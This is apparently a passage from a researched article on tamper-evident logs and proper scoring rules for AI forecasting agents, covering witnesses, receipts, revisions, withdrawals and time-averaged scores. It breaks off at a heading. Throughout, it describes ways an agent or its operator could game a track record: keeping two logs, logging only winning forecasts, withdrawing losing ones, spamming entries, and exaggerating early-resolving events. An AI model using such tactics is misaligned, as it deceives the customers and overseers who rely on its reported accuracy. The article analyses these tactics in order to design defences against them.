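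Accidents like this are not rare. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. He traces most of them to poor software design or operating mistakes, one to a security breach, and none to an operator trying to hide a certificate. The cause of four remains unknown. He estimates that better design would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures. A failed check on an agent's track record is therefore good evidence that the log changed but weak evidence of cheating.

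### One log for customers and another for auditors

A dishonest operator can get around all these checks by keeping two logs. The auditor sees one with all 1,000 forecasts, while customers see one with only the 500 that turned out well. Each log grows properly, so anyone who sees only one will find nothing wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the solution outside their specification.

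Outsiders can solve this by comparing what they have seen. Transparency.dev, a website for developers of such logs, describes organizations called witnesses that do this. A witness keeps the last top hash it approved for each log. When the operator presents a new top hash, the witness requests the short proof that the new log contains everything in the old one, and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any top hash without enough signatures.

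Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. To maintain two conflicting logs, the operator needs six signatures, so at least one witness must sign both, through dishonesty or carelessness. If readers require four signatures, the operator needs eight, and at least three witnesses must sign both. But requiring four also makes the log less reliable, because it cannot publish anything while two witnesses are offline.

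Witnesses are especially important for forecasting agents because a company that logs its own agent's forecasts both produces the entries and runs the log, and it has an obvious interest in the results. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that an ordinary online service that adds a log also fills both roles. By contrast, a separate organization can log the certificates that a certificate authority issues.

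In August 2026, the 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* proposed witnessed logs for the identity, history and memory of AI agents. It is an independent draft, and no standards body has adopted it.

### Getting the forecast into the log

Hashing cannot reveal a forecast that the operator never logged. An operator could wait a week, see which forecasts the news supports, and log only those. The log would correctly date them to the end of the week, but a customer who doesn't look closely could mistake them for the agent's full output.

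Certificate Transparency deals with this by making unlogged certificates useless. A log returns a signed receipt when it accepts a certificate, and major browsers reject certificates that lack enough receipts. The authority therefore has a strong reason to log every certificate its customers intend to use, including any it would prefer to hide.

Customers of a forecasting agent could adopt the same rule and ignore any forecast that arrives without a receipt. A trading firm's software could check for one before it places an order. The agent's operator would then have to log each forecast before knowing whether it was right for customers to use it. If a forecast later disappeared from the log, a single customer with the signed receipt could prove that the operator had broken its promise.

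A receipt is only as reliable as the log's software. In six of the fatal failures on Ayer's list, logs issued receipts for certificates and then failed to include them. Ayer links five of the six to a design in which the log issues the receipt before adding the certificate to the tree, and can lose the certificate in between. He recommends issuing a receipt only after the log has stored a new top hash that covers the entry. Customers then wait a little longer, which would be a nuisance for an agent that trades by the second but hardly noticeable on a question that stays open for months.

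Receipts cover only the forecasts that customers get, so they leave out an agent's private trial runs. Investors similarly don't see the new funds that investment companies test privately and close if they do badly.

### Revisions and withdrawals as new entries

If no one may change an old entry, a forecaster who wants to change a forecast has to add a new one. The log therefore needs a format that links each entry to the one it replaces and records what kind of change it is. Agent A's forecast on whether the European Central Bank will cut rates by March 31 might look like this:

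| Entry | Action | Probability | Issued | Logged | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | New forecast | 7% | December 1, 9:00 | December 1, 9:01 | |
| 119 | Corrects 118 | 70% | December 1, 9:04 | December 1, 9:05 | Missing digit |
| 163 | Revises 119 | 60% | January 15, 14:00 | January 15, 14:01 | New inflation figures |
| 207 | Withdraws 163 | None | February 20, 10:00 | February 20, 10:01 | Agent retired |

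Anyone can now work out the standing forecast for any date. It was 70% on January 1 and 60% on February 1, and there was none on March 1. The mistaken 7% is still visible, but readers can see that it lasted four minutes. The agent shouldn't decide what counts as a typing error, because it could use that label for any forecast that starts to look wrong. The platform could set a rule in advance that accepts corrections within ten minutes and treats later ones as revisions.

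Epidemic forecasters already have a shared archive. *The Zoltar forecast archive* (Reich, Cornell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that stores probabilistic forecasts from different teams in one standard format. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it held about 100 million rows of forecasts from more than 40 research teams. Zoltar records both when a forecast was issued and when its database entry was created.

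Forecasters who control the timing of their reports can delay the bad ones. *Strategic Delays and Clustering in Hedge Fund Reported Returns* (2017) shows that hedge funds tend to report poor months late, sometimes together with a better month that followed. Buying the funds that had reported on time and selling the late ones would have earned about 3% a year. An agent that logs its worst forecasts last could similarly look good for a while, even if its record eventually becomes complete. The platform therefore needs a deadline for logging each forecast, and the record needs to include both when the forecast was made and when it was logged, to show who missed the deadline.

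The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long kept financial filings in this way. Large investment managers must report their stock holdings every quarter. When a manager files a correction, EDGAR, the SEC's public database, keeps the original as well. Managers indicate on the form whether the amendment restates the earlier report or adds holdings to it, and since 2013 they have also been able to give a reason. In *Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?*, Cao, Da and colleagues (2025) collected 2,043 restatements by hedge fund companies from 1999 to 2018. They found explanations for only 90, such as "clerical error" and "wrong file was uploaded". AI agents will probably leave an optional reason field empty too, unless the platform rejects changes submitted without a reason.

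Cao and colleagues suspect that some of the original reports were deliberately wrong. Between the original filing and the restatement, the affected stocks earned about 0.185% a day more than standard models of stock returns would predict, as one would expect if funds had misreported their holdings to hide trades while they were still buying. The evidence is indirect, and many restatements surely correct honest mistakes. But the researchers could look for this pattern only because EDGAR had kept both versions.

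An agent could publicly log a cautious 50% while privately telling its customers 80%. The log would be complete and unaltered but wouldn't show what the agent had advised. Receipts help if they cover the exact text the customer received, because the customer can then compare it with the public entry.

Keeping every forecast forever can also conflict with a forecaster's right to privacy. As one compromise, the platform can log only a hash of each forecast, computed with a random secret, and store the text and the secret elsewhere. It can then erase both on request. Readers would still see that entry 118 once existed, and the scorer could treat it like a commitment the agent never revealed.

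None of this helps readers who look only at the headline score. Liu, Madsen and Zhou (2026), in *Strategic (Inconsistent) Disclosures and Sophisticated Investors*, compared hedge fund advisers' written disclosures with other public information about them. In 40% of cases, the advisers omitted or played down risks that appeared in the other sources. Their funds later performed worse, but attracted as much money as other funds and charged similar fees. It seems that even professional investors often fail to combine facts that are already public. A forecasting platform should therefore itself calculate an agent's headline score from the complete log, and print the number of missing and withdrawn forecasts beside it.

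## Scoring forecasts that are revised

When the log keeps every revision, an agent may have dozens of probabilities on a single question, and the scorer has to reduce them to one score. The method used can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and then resolves Yes. An agent called Early forecasts 70% for the first 50 days, 80% for the next 40 and 95% for the last 10. An agent called Late forecasts 50% for the first 98 days, then reads the news and forecasts 99% for the last two. In the table, S is the Brier score of a forecast, so lower is better.

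| Method | Formula | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast only | S(first) | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Last forecast only | S(last) | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Spot score | S(day 30) | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Fixed checkpoints | [S(day 25) + S(day 50) + S(day 75)] / 3 | 0.073 | 0.250 |
| Time average | [S(day 1) + … + S(day 100)] / 100 | 0.061 | 0.245 |

Late wins only when the last forecast alone is scored, but anyone who had to decide in the first three months would have done better using Early's forecasts. A sixth method pays agents for each improvement they make to a shared public forecast, and would give Early nearly all the money.

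### Scoring selected moments

Scoring only the first forecast shows how much an agent could foresee well in advance. But it gives the agent no reason to revise, so readers may see an outdated forecast for months. An agent that can choose when to make its first forecast can also wait until the news has mostly settled the question. The scorer must therefore require a forecast on the day the question opens, or soon after.

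Scoring only the last forecast mostly rewards forecasting close to resolution, though it also encourages agents to keep up with the news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models on prediction-market questions, groups forecasts by how long before resolution they were made. The Brier scores of both the models and the market generally improved as resolution approached. Some markets on live sports stay open during the game, when forecasting may require little more than checking the current score.

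An agent can even do better on its last forecast by ignoring a question until the end. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day and had AI agents forecast 330 events. The agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves. GPT-5.5's top answer was correct 24.8% of the time when it revised its forecasts as the news arrived, and 17.9% when it got no new articles. When it was first asked about each question one day before resolution, it got 31.2% right. Part of that gain probably came from giving each question its full attention and having no earlier forecast to stick to. Last-only scoring would rank this agent first, although it made no forecast on any question until the day before the question resolved.

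A spot score counts only the forecast standing at a time fixed in advance, which removes the advantage of forecasting late. Metaculus normally takes it when it reveals the crowd's forecast, so agents have to forecast before they can copy the crowd. The weakness of this method is that forecasts at other times do not count, so an agent can leave up a stale or misleading number, do all its research the day before the spot score, and stop updating afterward.

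The scorer could prevent this by choosing the scoring day at random from the question's scheduled life and keeping it secret until the question closes. An agent would then have to forecast honestly every day to maximize its expected score, which equals its time-averaged score. The platform should publish a cryptographic commitment to the day when the question opens, so that it can't later pick one that favors a particular agent. Each score would depend more on luck than a time average does, because only one day counts.

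Scoring at several checkpoints reduces that luck and shows how an agent's forecasts improve. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the 230 questions had 797 forecast dates in total. A simple average over all 797 gives more weight to questions with more dates, so the researchers weighted every question equally when they compared the early, middle and late stages. Checkpoints also suit AI agents that cost several dollars per forecast, because the operator knows how many forecasts to pay for. But agents that know the dates have no reason to update between them, so monthly checkpoints could leave people who use the forecasts every day with month-old numbers.

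### Averaging over time

With a time average, Early gains most of its lead in the first 90 days, when Late was still forecasting 50%. An agent can no longer get a good score by making an accurate forecast only at the end, and a mistake affects the score less if the agent corrects it quickly.

Metaculus took several years to settle how much weight to give the last forecast. It originally scored only that forecast. In October 2016, *New scoring system* (2016) introduced a time average to reward early forecasts over "just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". Eight days later, *Importance of final predictions restored* (2016) gave the last forecast extra weight again, because a forecast made just before closing now had almost no effect. On a 200-day question, the last day counts for 0.5% of the average. Metaculus also considered the crowd's closing forecast the most useful information it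 produced. In April 2022, *Discontinuing the Final Forecast Bonus* (2022) removed the extra weight so that scores would reward accuracy over the whole life of a question. That seems right for questions people act on while they are open, since there may be little left to decide by closing time.

The easiest way to game a time-averaged score is to copy the crowd's forecast every day. That forecast is usually better than most individual ones, so the copier gets a respectable score without contributing anything. On many tournament questions, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period, which can count for half or all of a forecaster's coverage.

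Comparing agents with the crowd reduces the reward for copying, but AI agents may copy anyway. Goel and colleagues ran three instances of DeepSeek V3.2 together and let them see only their combined forecast on each question. They told the agents that their scores would depend on doing better than the others, which rewards useful disagreement. The instances' forecasts still converged, whereas those of instances running alone drifted apart.

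A time average also makes a record look more reliable than it is. A hundred daily scores on one question all depend on a single outcome, so they are much weaker evidence of skill than scores on a hundred separate questions.

### When an average stays honest

All the methods in the table are weighted averages. With S(pₜ) for the score of the forecast standing on day t, and wₜ for the weight of that day, the total is

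w₁S(p₁) + w₂S(p₂) + … + wₙS(pₙ).

First-only scoring puts all the weight on the first day, last-only scoring puts it all on the last day, and a plain time average weights every day equally. The weighted total is proper if S is a proper scoring rule and the weights are fixed in advance, regardless of the outcome or the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent is choosing its forecast for day 40. That forecast affects only the term w₄₀S(p₄₀) in its total score. Because the weight w₄₀ is fixed, the agent maximizes its expected total by maximizing the expected value of S on that day, and under a proper scoring rule it does this by reporting the probability it actually believes. The same reasoning applies to every other day with a positive weight. On days with zero weight, the forecast doesn't affect the total, so the agent has no incentive to report honestly. A method that gives most days zero weight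 can therefore be proper and still produce useless forecasts for most of a question's life.

An agent can exploit weights that depend on its own choices. Suppose a platform averages over log entries instead of days. Late could keep its forecast at 50% for 99 days and then submit 99 entries of 97% on the last day. The 50% entry would score 0.25 and each 97% entry would score 0.0009, for an average of 0.003. This would be tedious for a person, but a script could do it in a second. Weighting by time prevents this because 99 identical entries on one day still cover only one day.

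Weights that depend on the outcome are harder to spot. Suppose the scoring formula multiplies an agent's score by a if the event happens and by b if it does not. An agent that believes the event has probability q then gets the best expected score by reporting

aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

This equals q only when a and b are equal. The formula holds for both the Brier score and the log score, so switching between them doesn't help.

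### Questions that end early

Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline often have this problem. "Will the prime minister leave office this year?" can resolve Yes on any day, but it can't resolve No until the end of December.

Last-only scoring rewards the absurd strategy of forecasting 100% every day before the deadline and giving an honest forecast only on the last day. If the question ends on any earlier day, the answer must be Yes, so 100% is the best forecast. If it stays open, the agent can revise the next day, and the earlier forecast will never count.

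A time average can go wrong in a similar way. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged the Brier score over the days until a question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen studied this rule with an imagined event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise never happens. If it doesn't happen, the question runs for a year before resolving No. The forecaster gives a probability p for the first two weeks, then drops to 0% if nothing has happened.

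If the event happens, the first two weeks are the question's whole life, so p gets all the weight. If it does not, p counts for only 2 of 52 weeks. The expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

With q for the chance of the event and w for the share of the year taken up by the first two weeks, the best report is

q / (q + (1 − q)w) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% therefore does best by reporting 74%. This lowers the expected Brier score from 0.081 to 0.026 and makes the forecaster appear far more skilled than one who honestly reports 10%.

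The distortion grows as the period in which the event can happen gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and can't happen later, the formula gives a best report of 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% for this case, but they seem to have entered the 1% chance as 1. The distortion is smaller if the event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through the question and can't happen later, in which case the best report is 75%.

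Real forecasts may show the effect. On a Good Judgment Open question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister by April 2021, the crowd's initial probability was much higher than simple models of the passage of time would suggest. This is weak evidence because it is only one question, and Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters were doing this consciously. But forecasters could learn the habit just by watching which forecasts scored well, and an AI agent trained on such scores could learn it too, without anyone intending to cheat.

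The company behind the site, Good Judgment Inc, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it during a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

### How truncation repairs the average

Metaculus fixes the problem by always averaging over the question's scheduled life. If a question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero. Metaculus calls this "score truncation". Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same fix under the heading "Do not truncate the participation rate", so the two sources use "truncate" in opposite senses.

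In the two-week example, the first two weeks now count for 2/52 of the total whether or not the event happens. The expected score becomes

(2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²] = (2/52) × [0.09 + (p − 0.1)²],

which is lowest at p = 10%. The table compares the expected Brier scores.

| Report for the first two weeks | Average until resolution | Average over the scheduled year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.081 | 0.0035 |
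| 50% | 0.034 | 0.0096 |
| 74% | 0.026 | 0.0192 |
| 100% | 0.035 | 0.0346 |

Truncation lets a question's resolution date affect which days count, but this is harmless because the agent already knows whether the question is still open when it makes today's forecast. Averaging until resolution, by contrast, makes the weight of today's forecast depend on what happens later.

This fix gives some correct forecasts low scores. On Metaculus' scale, a forecast of 80% on an event that happens scores +68. If the event happens two weeks into a year-long question, the forecaster gets 2/52 of that, or +2.6. Metaculus' FAQ addresses this in an entry called "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

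A Brier score of zero is perfect, so truncation makes every agent's average look better when questions resolve early. Truncation doesn't change which report is best, but it makes a raw average of 0.0035 weak evidence of skill. The scorer should subtract the score of a reference forecast over the same days.

Truncation also relies on agents revising their forecasts as time passes. Suppose the agent in the example makes one forecast and never revises it. That forecast is scored for 52 weeks if the event does not happen, but for only two if it does. The agent then gets its best expected score by reporting 0.4%, even though it believes the probability is 10%. A busy person may forget to revise, but an AI agent can follow a schedule that automatically lowers its forecast when the two weeks are up.

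### Paying for each improvement

A time average rewards an agent for having a good forecast, even if everybody else has the same one. The remaining method pays only for what a revision adds. If the public forecast moves from p to p′, the agent that moved it receives

S(p′) − S(p)

once the outcome is known, where S is now the log score, so higher is better. An agent that makes the public forecast worse has to pay. Economists call this a market scoring rule. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) credits the economist Robin Hanson with the idea and describes it as a "sequentially shared strictly proper scoring rule".

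Suppose only one agent changes the public forecast. The forecast starts at 50%, the agent moves it to 60%, then to 40% and finally to 80%, and the event happens.

| Revision | Payment |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | ln(0.6/0.5) = +0.18 |
| 60% to 40% | ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 |
| 40% to 80% | ln(0.8/0.4) = +0.69 |
| Total | ln(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 |

The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the payments always add up to S(pₙ) − S(p₀), where p₀ is the starting point and pₙ is the last forecast. For one agent working alone, payment by improvement is therefore last-only scoring with a constant subtracted. It has the same faults, including that the agent loses nothing by waiting until the last day.

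This changes when Early and Late update a shared public forecast. If it starts at 50%, Early's three forecasts move it to 95% and earn ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64. Late then moves it to 99% and earns 0.04. An agent earns very little by repeating news that the public forecast already reflects. The total payout on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50% can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so the funder knows the maximum cost in advance.

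Some AI agents could already earn money if forecasters were paid for improving on the market price. In the simulation by Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5 sometimes changed its forecast before Polymarket's prices moved, including on the winner of the Super Bowl. On Nepal's next prime minister, its forecast moved in the same direction as the market but a little later, partly because its news archive lacked social media posts. Averaging its score over time could give it a good result on both questions, while paying for improvements on the market price would reward it only on questions where it moved first.

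### When to reveal what you know

When several agents share a public forecast, the best time for each to report depends on what the others will publish. An agent that can report only once should do so truthfully, because it cannot affect the forecast it starts from. But *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes that agents that can report more than once may gain by withholding information or bluffing.

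In the standard example, Alice forecasts first, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose both have read the same report, which raises the chance of an event from 50% to 80%. If Alice moves the public forecast to 80% right away, she can expect to earn 0.19. If she waits, Bob will move it there and she will earn nothing. Alice should therefore update on her first turn, because her information and Bob's are substitutes.

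Now suppose Alice and Bob hold pieces of information that are complements. Each has secretly tossed a coin, and the event happens only if the coins match. If Alice announces her coin first, the public forecast stays at 50%, because one coin alone doesn't change the chance of a match. She earns nothing, but Bob can then work out the answer and earn 0.69. She does better to wait for Bob to announce his coin and then earn the 0.69 herself.

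*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) shows that, under the log score, it is an equilibrium for Alice to reveal her information on her first turn if it is a substitute for Bob's, and on her last turn if it is a complement. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove a broader result for any number of traders. If their information consists of strong enough substitutes, then in every equilibrium they all report truthfully at nearly the first opportunity. This is encouraging for AI agents that mostly read the same news. Agents with private data that becomes valuable only in combination have more reason to wait.

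### An expert who keeps getting news

Alice and Bob have fixed pieces of information in those examples, but a forecasting agent usually learns something new every day. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, study one expert who keeps learning in this way. The public predicts a quantity such as the price of a commodity on a future date. The public's estimate moves randomly toward the true value as news arrives. The expert always knows a fixed share of what the public has yet to learn, and receives the change in log score that each forecast causes.

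Ban and colleagues prove that, in their model, the expert does not gain by misleading the public with a false forecast and then collecting a reward for correcting it. Suppose the expert knows 60% of what remains uncertain. Ten days before the outcome, it shifts its forecast two units from the truth, planning to correct the error five days later. The lie lowers its expected reward by 0.50. Public news removes some of the error over those five days, so the expert earns back only 0.36 by correcting the rest.

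They also show that the expert should make a truthful forecast every time it may speak, because an expert who can revise loses nothing by speaking now. In their earlier work, the expert had only one forecast to make, so it might pass up a chance to speak in the hope of a better one later. For an expert who knows 60% of the remaining uncertainty and may speak on each of 365 days, their formula gives an expected total of 2.17, compared with 0.46 for a single forecast on the first day. The total grows roughly as ½q log t, where q is the share the expert knows and t is the number of days. With one well-timed forecast, it grows much more slowly, as q log log t.

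The result is encouraging for platforms that want agents to revise often, but it depends on the expert getting new information that nobody could have predicted from the old. In a counterexample from Ban and colleagues, the true value is 100 and the public will soon receive a signal of 103. The expert gets one signal before the public does and another afterward, each equally likely to be 103 or 97. Anyone who sees both a 103 and a 97 can average them to find the answer. If the expert truthfully announces its first signal, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer before the expert's next turn. If the expert hides it, the expert has a 75% chance of being able to announce the answer itself. Under any scoring rule, the expert should therefore not report its first signal truthfully.

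Several other assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to AI agents. It covers a single expert and a continuous quantity, and Ban and colleagues warn that it may fail for yes-or-no questions, which make up most of what AI agents forecast. The dates on which the expert may speak must also be fixed, because an agent that gets another turn only when it disagrees strongly with the public may exaggerate to get one. Finally, the public must already know how good the expert is, but people consult a track record to find that out.

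With several forecasters, the platform can encourage early honesty by paying less for later improvements. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) shows that if payments shrink fast enough to make a forecaster report promptly and truthfully in every exchange with one other forecaster, they do the same in a larger group. The discount depends only on when an agent makes a forecast, so it doesn't favor Yes or No. But it also makes late news less profitable to report, so an agent may not bother to research it.

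### Forecasters who want their reward early

A rule that scores each day's forecast correctly can still fail if forecasters care when they are rewarded. Someone who predicts that a volcano will erupt within 20 years may be proved right next month but can't be proved wrong until the 20 years are over. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that an impatient forecaster therefore has an incentive to exaggerate the chance of events that can happen early.

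They use a best-of-three series that Alice leads 1–0. If the players are evenly matched, she has a 50% chance of winning the series in the second game and a 25% chance of winning it in the third, so the honest forecast is 75%. Bob can't win until the third game. Let μ be the true probability, e the chance that the event happens early, and r the extra value the forecaster places on an early reward. Under the Brier score, the best report is

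(μ + er) / (1 + er).

With r = 20%, this is (0.75 + 0.10) / 1.10, or 77%. On a question about whether Bob will win, the same forecaster should say 23% instead of 25%. This is the early-resolution exploit, except that the unequal weights come from the forecaster's impatience instead of the scoring formula, so truncation can't remove it.

Hoga and Lehmann tested the idea on 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They compared 775 questions about events on a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Their main analysis covers 202 active forecasters and adjusts for differences between topics. For fixed-date events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9%. For events that could happen early, the average forecast was 36.4% when they happened 30% of the time and about 79% when they happened 70% of the time.

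Impatience is probably only part of the explanation. The median forecast looked 118 days ahead. A forecaster who believed 70% would report 79% only if they valued an immediate reward about 60% more than the same reward four months later, which seems like a large difference even when the reward is online points. Forecasters may also revise too slowly. The chance that something will happen by a deadline usually falls as days pass and nothing happens, so a forecaster who copies an outdated crowd forecast will be too high.

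Hoga and Lehmann argue against a simple psychological bias as the explanation because questions that ask whether something will *not* happen show the opposite error. But slow revision would produce that pattern too. Their results also hold when they keep only each person's first forecast on a question. This is evidence against slow revision by that person, who could still have copied an outdated crowd forecast.

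An AI agent's operator might need a good record before the next round of funding, which creates an incentive to make forecasts that score well early. A leaderboard can create the same incentive by scoring questions as soon as they resolve. Suppose it lists 100 year-long questions, each with a 10% chance of resolving Yes in the first two weeks and no chance after that. After two weeks, about 10 have resolved, all Yes. Counting only opening forecasts, an agent that said 90% on every question has a Brier score of 0.01, while an honest agent that said 10% has 0.81. The leaderboard ranks the honest agent lower until the remaining questions resolve No at the end of the year, when the two scores become about 0.73 and 0.09.

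The simplest defense is to score no question before its scheduled closing date, even if it resolves early. Hoga and Lehmann applied a similar filter to their own data and consider rewards on a fixed date the best option in most areas. Waiting delays feedback on long questions, though, and can't stop people from praising a forecaster as soon as a prediction comes true. The alternatives they discuss are harder to carry out. To make later rewards larger, a platform would need to know how impatient each forecaster is, and to correct the forecasts afterward, it would need to know how much each forecaster had exaggerated. Removing the rewards would leave forecasters' reputations at stake and give them less reason to be accurate.

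*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski et al.) instead scores forecasts before the outcome is known, using an estimate of the outcome called a proxy. On data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, the method was competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. Whether it rewards honest forecasts depends on the proxy. If the proxy is the crowd's forecast and the crowd is wrong, an agent gets the best score by predicting what the crowd will say.

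## Scoring forecasts that are withdrawn

A withdrawn forecast leaves days with no number to score. The scorer's rule for those days determines whether an agent gains by withdrawing a forecast that has started to look wrong. The ignorant agent with 1,000 questions is a good test of each rule. It forecasts 80% on every question, then halfway through withdraws the 500 forecasts that the news contradicts. If it had kept all its forecasts, its Brier score would have been 0.34.

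### From 0.10 to 0.34

When the record-keeper drops every withdrawn question, the agent scores 0.10 and looks like an expert. A less generous record-keeper could weight each question by how long the forecast stood. The 500 surviving forecasts then count in full, and the 500 withdrawn ones count half:

(500 × 0.10 + 250 × 0.58) / 750 = 0.26.

The agent no longer beats a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, but by withdrawing early it still scores better than 0.34. The weights depend on the agent's own choices, so it can give less weight to forecasts it expects to be wrong.

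The scorer can remove this advantage by carrying the last forecast forward, which means scoring the withdrawn forecast until the question closes. The agent then scores 0.34, the same as if it had left the forecast in place.

Averaging each question's score over the days the forecast stood, then weighting all 1,000 questions equally, also gives 0.34. But this method rewards forecasting late. An agent that waits for the news and then enters the public probability scores 0.09, because the days before it entered a forecast don't count.

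A generous rule also distorts the opening forecast. Suppose an agent correctly believes that each question has a 50% chance of resolving yes, and plans to withdraw its forecast whenever the news is bad. If the record-keeper drops withdrawn questions, only those that good news has raised to 90% will count, so the agent's best opening forecast is 90% on every question. If the record-keeper weights forecasts by how long they stood, the best opening forecast is about 63%. Under carry-forward, it is 50%.

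### Filling in the missing days

Carry-forward is one form of imputation, which means filling in a missing value by rule. The scorer could instead fill the gap with a forecast the agent never made. In the table, every question counts for its full scheduled duration, and only the second half of each of the 500 withdrawn questions needs filling.

| Value used after withdrawal | Brier score on the 500 withdrawn questions | Brier score on all 1,000 |
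|---|---|---|
| The agent's last forecast (80%) | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.415 | 0.2575 |
| The public probability (10%) | 0.335 | 0.2175 |
| The worst possible score (1) | 0.79 | 0.445 |

Filling in the public probability for withdrawn forecasts gives the agent credit for news it never used. An agent that updated all 1,000 forecasts would score only slightly better, at 0.215. Giving the worst possible score makes sense when an agent refuses to reveal a forecast it committed to, but a withdrawn forecast is already public, and such a harsh penalty would make the agent leave up a number it no longer believes.

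Sempere and Lawsen suggest a related rule for questions that a forecaster has not answered. The platform scores the forecaster as if they had entered the community's median until they enter something else, and averages their scores over all questions. Skipping a question then gives the forecaster a worse score than answering it would have, if the community is wrong and the forecaster could have corrected it. However, the rule doesn't reward whoever forecasts first and gives the others something to start from.

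Another option is to treat absence as average performance, as *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does in its analysis of forecasting tournaments. A forecaster who skips a whole season scores zero, which is the average, and one who answers only a few questions scores close to zero. Someone who beats the average by 0.20 on five questions out of 100 and skips the rest scores 0.01 overall, so a short lucky streak can't put them in first place. However, bad forecasters can raise their scores to the average by not taking part.

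### Scoring absence as zero

The next rule fixes the weights in advance, as for revisions. It scores each day's forecast by its gain over a constant 50% forecast, and this gain equals 0.25 minus the forecast's Brier score. A day without a forecast scores zero. Metaculus does the same with scores based on the log score.

On the 500 surviving forecasts, the agent gains 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. On the others, it loses 0.33 for the first half of the question's life and nothing for the second, for an average of −0.165. The average across both groups is −0.0075. The table compares this with the agent's other options, and also gives the results with the public probability as the reference, which is 50% before the news and 90% or 10% afterward.

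| What the agent does after opening at 80% | Gain over a constant 50% | Gain over the public probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves every forecast at 80% | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Withdraws the 500 that the news contradicts | −0.0075 | −0.0475 |
| Updates all 1,000 to the public probability | +0.035 | −0.045 |

Withdrawing a forecast limits the loss, but updating it scores better. Almost all of the difference comes from the 500 contradicted questions, where the agent scores zero after withdrawing but could score 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 a day by updating its forecast to 10%.

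This holds for any honest agent that trusts its own probabilities. If it believes an event has probability q and says so, it expects to gain

0.25 − q(1 − q) = (q − 0.5)²,

which is never negative. Silence is equivalent to a forecast of 50%, so it is the right choice only for an agent that would have said 50% anyway.

The second column shows that the +0.035 is not evidence of skill. When scored against the public probability, the agent loses whatever it does, because it had no basis for opening at 80% and gains nothing by repeating the news. An agent that never forecast would score zero in both columns, which is better than this agent's score in five of the six cells.

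Readers can accidentally undo the rule by dividing an agent's score by its coverage to get a "score per day forecast". The withdrawing agent had a forecast standing 75% of the time, so its score per day forecast is −0.0075 / 0.75 = −0.01. This equals 0.25 minus the 0.26 from weighting by time standing, so dividing by coverage restores the old incentive to withdraw. Reports should instead list coverage as a separate number next to the score.

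### Settlement at exit

Scoring absence as zero still lets the agent avoid being penalized for a bad forecast after withdrawing it. Carry-forward prevents this, but the final score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which takes decades on some questions. By then, the operator may have retired the agent or gone out of business.

A different rule would settle the account when the agent leaves. Let p be the forecast it withdraws and r the reference probability at that moment, such as a market price. The scorer charges the agent the Brier score that p would get on average if r were correct:

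r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p².

If a forecast of 80% is withdrawn when the reference is at 10%, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58. The platform can substitute this penalty for the score on the remaining days only, or on the whole question if it wants to finalize the score immediately.

If the reference is correct given everything known at the time, the agent can't expect to gain by withdrawing. In every situation where it might withdraw, the charge equals the average score it would get by staying. By the law of iterated expectations, an overall average equals the average of the averages within each situation, so the agent's overall average is the same whichever forecasts it withdraws. In the example, the 500 withdrawn forecasts are charged 0.58 each and the 500 surviving ones average 0.10, so the overall average is 0.34 again.

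Honest updating still gives a much better expected score than withdrawing. An agent that moves to 10% on the day of the news expects a score of 0.09 on the same questions from then on. Settlement is therefore hard on an agent that has to shut down, since it is scored for the remaining months on a forecast that it would otherwise have corrected.

No published scoring rule appears to match this one exactly. The nearest is the proxy scoring of Witkowski et al., which scores a forecast by its squared distance from an estimate of the probability. The settlement charge can be rewritten as

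(p − r)² + r(1 − r),

and proxy scoring uses only the first part. That works well for comparing forecasters on the same question, because the second part is the same for all of them. As a price for leaving, it would be far too low. An agent at 80% when the reference is also at 80% would pay nothing, instead of the 0.16 it could expect by staying, and every agent would withdraw as soon as the crowd agreed with it.

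Traders in prediction markets already face a form of settlement at exit. Under the market scoring rule, which *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) also describes, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% gains 0.47 if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it does not. If the price then falls to 10%, the position is worth 0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × (−0.92), or about −0.78, and a trader who sells at that price takes that loss.

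### When the reference is wrong

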